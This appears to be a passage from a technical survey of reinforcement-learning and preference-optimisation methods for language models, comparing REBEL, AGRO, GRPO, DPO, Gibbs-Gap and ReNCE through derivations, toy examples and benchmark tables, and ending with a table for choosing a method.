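Several methods since 2024 train a policy to equalise the adjusted rewards of responses to the same prompt. A response's adjusted reward is its reward minus its implicit reward, $a(y) = r(y) - r_\theta(y)$. The methods aim for equality because at π\*, every response to a prompt has the same adjusted reward, $\beta \log Z$. The training responses can come from any source that covers the alternatives.

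Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn this into a series of regression problems. In each round they draw one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another from a base distribution, which can be $\pi_t$ or a fixed dataset. They then fit the new policy by minimising the sum of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right) - \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\right)^2.$$

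Here 1/η corresponds to β, and the current policy replaces the original reference policy. If the fit is exact, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and renormalises, which is mirror descent. One Gauss-Newton step on the regression gives the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy rather than in the parameters. Gao and colleagues also prove that if the regressions succeed, the resulting policy performs at least nearly as well as any policy that the collected data cover.

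In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) keep a fixed reference and minimise a squared loss on pairs from fixed sampling distributions. The optimal policy is the loss's unique minimiser, and the loss uses no importance weights. Its gradient looks like a policy gradient with a baseline computed from the other response in the pair. IPO and the ordinary policy gradient are special cases. Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the method on a small bandit problem (a single choice among a few options) and on summarisation. For summarisation they treated a learned reward as the truth, so the results show how well the method optimises a given score, but not whether people would prefer the summaries.

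Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, extend the loss from pairs to groups. Their method, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), minimises half the variance of the adjusted reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AGRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \mu}\big(a(y)\big).$$

The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance of a single draw, so the pair loss above is twice this one, and AGRO's descent direction on fresh samples is $\beta\,\nabla_\theta J$. For any sampler μ that can produce every response, π\* is the unique minimiser among policies that can also produce every response.

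When the samples come from an older policy, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is no longer zero, so the choice of baseline changes the expected update. The variance loss sets the baseline to the average adjusted reward of the samples. Tang and colleagues compared AGRO with an ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient in a small tabular problem, drawing all the samples from the reference policy. AGRO converged to π\*, while the policy gradient, without importance weights, generally did not.

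If the trainer also differentiates through the sampling, the gradient gains a term that pushes the policy towards responses whose adjusted rewards vary little. Tang and colleagues show that this full gradient has the same optimum for an unrestricted policy but takes a different path, so only the gradient computed with the samples held fixed matches the gradient of J.

Squared losses also have a statistical advantage. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so a label on a confidently predicted pair gives little information about the exact gap. According to *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026), replacing the logistic link with a linear regression removes the exponential factors that this flattening introduces into error bounds. The result assumes linear rewards, log-linear policies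 and good coverage. It also requires numerical rewards, which contain information that votes lack.

### One gradient step or a complete fit

A trainer who takes a single gradient step on the squared loss and then resets the reference ends up with a familiar algorithm. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, start from K responses to one prompt and the loss

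$$\frac{1}{K^2 (1+\tau)^2} \sum_{i<j} \big(a(y_i) - a(y_j)\big)^2,$$

with the current policy as the reference and τ in the role of β. At that point the implicit rewards are zero, and the descent direction is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

This is REINFORCE with the group's average reward as its baseline, which is the core of GRPO. The derivation doesn't depend on where the responses came from. Yao and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee convergence on arbitrary data, because a step towards the solution of one regression may not be a step towards the best policy.

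They illustrate the problem with an example that has three actions. Suppose an old policy chose A, B and C with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. The average reward is 0.69. Repeated steps on these samples change each logit at a constant rate, equal to the action's share of the samples times its reward minus the average: 0.016 for A, 0.088 for B and −0.104 for C. B's logit grows fastest, so the policy ends up always choosing B, although A has a higher reward. Fitting the squared loss completely, with the old policy as a fixed reference and β = 0.05, would instead give A a probability of 0.77.

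Yao and colleagues recommend limiting each update and shaping the data, for instance by discarding some low-reward samples. They also found that in GRPO, clipping, which stops an update once a probability has changed by a set ratio, matters much more than importance weights.

### Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, replace the variance with a different measure of spread. For m responses to a prompt from some earlier policy, the loss is

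$$\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{a(y_i)/\beta}\right) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(y_i).$$

It is zero when all the adjusted rewards are equal and positive otherwise. When their spread is small compared with β, it is approximately AGRO's loss divided by β. With unlimited samples from the current policy, it equals the shortfall in J, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\theta)$.

However, an equal value doesn't imply an equal gradient. When the loss is computed on fresh samples and differentiated with those samples held fixed, the descent direction is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, which is the direction of supervised fine-tuning on responses from the optimal policy. Its cosine with the gradient of J is 0.99 in the first three-response example and 0.96 in the one with rewards of 10, 1 and 0. This method follows the policy gradient less closely than AGRO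 does, even though its loss is a better measure of progress.

With samples from the old policy, the shortfall in J is at most the loss times the largest ratio of any response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio can be enormous for long text, as in the earlier coverage theorem, so Zhang and Zhang prove a separate bound for finite groups. When the loss is small and the old policy covers the necessary responses, a single response from the trained policy gets nearly as much reward as the best of K responses from the old one.

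They trained models of two sizes on mathematics problems. When the learner trained on up to 128 minibatches before collecting new samples, instead of 8, the accuracy of GRPO and AGRO declined, while their own method's held steady. Updating the reference policy periodically had the largest effect, raising their method's average over five benchmarks from 32.96 with a fixed reference to 46.58.

### When following the exact gradient is slow

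A policy-gradient step can raise expected reward while making the best response less likely. Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 and rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0. Each response has its own logit, and there is no KL penalty. One step of size 1 along the exact gradient of expected reward raises B's logit by 0.060 and A's by only 0.027, because B is more likely. Expected reward rises from 0.865 to 0.876, but A's probability falls from 0.200 to 0.198.

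In this example the fall is slight and reverses once C has nearly vanished. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where the fall is severe. The initial model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six, and REINFORCE uses exact gradients with separate logits. Expected reward rises in the first phase of training, while the probability of the best response falls to about $e^{-c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, where ε is the permitted final shortfall in reward and c is a constant. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about one in 22,000. The gradient then almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

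A KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent it. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to come within ε of the highest reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after most of the damage is done. A squared loss on fresh pairs has the same gradient as J, so it would follow the same path if the trainer kept the reference fixed. Training can therefore be inefficient even when the loss gradient matches the policy gradient. However, the theorem describes a specially constructed problem and doesn't show how often language models meet the same conditions.

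Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference to the latest policy from time to time. A strong penalty can then keep the policy close to its starting point in each round, where the best response is still reasonably common, while the policy moves a long way over many rounds. For models in which only a final layer on fixed features is trained, they prove that the total number of samples and gradient steps needed depends on how often the initial model finds a best response. The result covers variants of PPO and GRPO with resets, an on-policy version of REBEL, and the squared losses that the Kimi developers used.

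Resets also weaken the restraint on the policy, as in the repeated rounds of DPO described earlier. Zhang and Zhang show that T rounds at a given β, each solved exactly, give the same result as one round at β/T. The extra freedom is useful when a program checks each answer reliably, but with a learned reward it also lets the policy exploit mistakes in the scores.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaving out clipping and length adjustments, the update for one prompt is

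$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}\,\big(\bar{g}^{+} - \bar{g}^{-}\big),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct responses in the group, and $\bar{g}^{+}$ and $\bar{g}^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses. From this form, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning (2026)* states the link as a theorem: both updates are averages of the same differences between a correct and an incorrect response's gradients, with different positive weights.

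Two updates can put positive weights on the same pairwise differences and still disagree. DPO and the gradient of J do so in the example with rewards of 10, 1 and 0, where they move B in opposite directions. Zhang and Stratos (2026) object in *ReNCE* that the definition of a contrastive loss in *It Takes Two* covers any method that pushes good and bad responses in opposite directions.

The claim holds exactly in one case, when the trainer samples two responses per prompt and discards the pair if both are right or both are wrong. If the policy solves the problem with probability p, a usable pair appears with probability 2p(1 − p). GRPO's expected update is then proportional to the gradient of p, and so is DPO's at the reference policy. Larger groups, or a different way of choosing DPO's pairs, change how much weight each problem gets.

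| Method at the reference policy | Weight of a problem with 50% success, relative to one with 90% |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 2.8 |
| GRPO, two responses | 2.8 |
| Online DPO, two responses, ties discarded | 2.8 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1.7 |
| Online DPO, one usable pair from every problem | 1.0 |

Once the policy has moved away from the reference, DPO also gives less weight to pairs the policy already ranks confidently, which GRPO doesn't do.

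The comparison is useful in practice even if the two algorithms differ. Wu and colleagues found that training with groups of two responses kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of groups of 16, using 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time. They attribute this to the contrast between responses to the same prompt, which cancels part of the noise that the two gradients share.

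### A policy gradient with a learned reward

A developer who has only preference labels can fit a reward model and use its scores in a policy gradient or a squared loss. Neither the logistic compression nor a mismatch between old pairs and the current policy then distorts the policy update.

Errors in the scores do distort it, however. Sahu and Wells note that the learned reward is only a noisy stand-in for the one that the annotators used. If it equals the true reward plus an error e(y), the gradient that the trainer follows is

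$$\nabla_\theta \hat{J} = \nabla_\theta J + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(e(y) - \bar{e})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error over the policy's responses. An error that is the same for every response has no effect. An error that varies between responses raises the probability of those that the model overrates.

In the first three-response example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. If the reward model scores B at 3, even the first exact policy-gradient step lowers true expected reward, because it raises B's probability at the expense of A's. If instead B's score is correct but C, the rare and worst response, gets a score of 12, a first step of size 0.1 slightly raises true expected reward, from 1.450 to 1.455, because it lowers B's probability more than it raises C's. But the policy that maximises the regularised score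 gives C a probability above 0.999, so its true expected reward is close to zero. True expected reward therefore rises and then falls, as researchers see in over-optimised policies, even with an exact gradient and a KL penalty throughout.

Capping scores at the highest level the labels support can limit the harm. With a cap of 2, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.07 and earns a true reward of 1.63. The squared loss has the same weakness, because its gradient matches that of J only for the reward used to compute the loss.

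Even when the reward is right, a PPO update is not an exact step along the gradient of J, because clipping sets some gradients to zero. Gao and colleagues also argue that clipping neither guarantees that the policy stays close to the previous one nor adapts the limit to each response.

### DPO against PPO and newer methods

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO had no consistent winner. In the 2023 film-review experiment, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with PPO, DPO and two simpler policy gradients on summarisation, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that REBEL matched or sometimes beat PPO and clearly beat offline DPO. REBEL used new responses and a learned reward, while DPO used fixed pairs, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

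Tests on reasoning problems make a closer comparison possible, because every method can use fresh responses and the same automatic checker. Lanchantin and colleagues found in 2025 that online DPO and GRPO were about equal. Zhang and Stratos repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, and added DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, along with their own method, ReNCE. For each prompt, ReNCE samples eight responses from the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and calls those with the highest reward positive and the rest negative. It then maximises, on average over the positives,

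$$\log \frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)} + \sum_{y' \text{ negative}} e^{s(y')}}.$$

The score s is the implicit reward relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, plus a margin that makes low-reward responses harder to outscore. With one negative and no margin, the objective is DPO's for that pair. ReNCE also uses a KL penalty and trains only on problems where at least half the sampled answers are wrong.

The table gives accuracy on six mathematics tests. The two from AIME, a competition for school students, have only 30 questions each. The last two columns average the published scores for each group of tests.

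| Method | All six tests | Two AIME tests | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4 | 25.9 | 56.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.8 | 34.6 | 69.4 |
| GRPO | 60.3 | 46.3 | 67.4 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 42.5 | 71.4 |
| ReNCE | 63.0 | 48.3 | 70.3 |

Zhang and Stratos conclude that GRPO and DAPO significantly outperform online DPO. But GRPO's lead comes entirely from the AIME tests, and DPO scored higher on each of the other four tests. The reported standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 9 to 19 points across methods, so we can't tell from these results how the methods rank. DAPO's lead over DPO is a little more consistent, but it is also largest on AIME.

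The training setups differed as well as the losses. The DPO runs took 16 updates on each batch of responses, while GRPO took four because 16 made it much worse. GRPO trained for 200 rounds of sampling, DPO and DAPO for 80, and ReNCE for 50. The rules for discarding easy problems also differed. No DPO run used ReNCE's filter and margin, so the comparison can't show that ReNCE's loss is better. The results are still evidence that all four methods can substantially improve the same model when the rewards are checkable and the samples are recent.

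### Choosing a method

The decision depends on the feedback, how many new responses the developer can sample, and the size of the reward gaps. Gaps are small here if most are below 1. If a numerical reward is on another scale, the developer should convert the gaps to the scale on which the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model before comparing them with 1. With a restricted model, a policy gradient is worth testing even when the table suggests DPO, since small gaps don't guarantee that the two methods agree throughout training.

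| Available feedback | Sampling budget | Reward gaps | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference labels | Enough for evaluation only | Small | Offline DPO, stopped at the best score on fresh responses |
| Fixed preference labels | Enough for evaluation only | Large, or votes nearly unanimous | IPO, or DPO with early stopping |
| Judges who can label new pairs | New pairs every few updates | Small | Online DPO |
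| Judges who can label new pairs | New pairs every few updates | Large | Online DPO or IPO if win rate is the goal; otherwise collect ratings or fit a reward model |
| Fixed labels and a learned reward model | Many new responses | Any | Policy gradient with a fixed reference, capped scores and an independent judge |
| Reliable numerical reward | Old or fixed responses | Any | AGRO or Gibbs-Gap, after checking that good responses are in the data |
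| Reliable right-or-wrong check | Many new responses | One size only | GRPO or online DPO, whichever is easier to run |
| Reliable numerical reward | Many new responses | Large | Policy gradient or squared pair loss, with reference resets if progress stalls |
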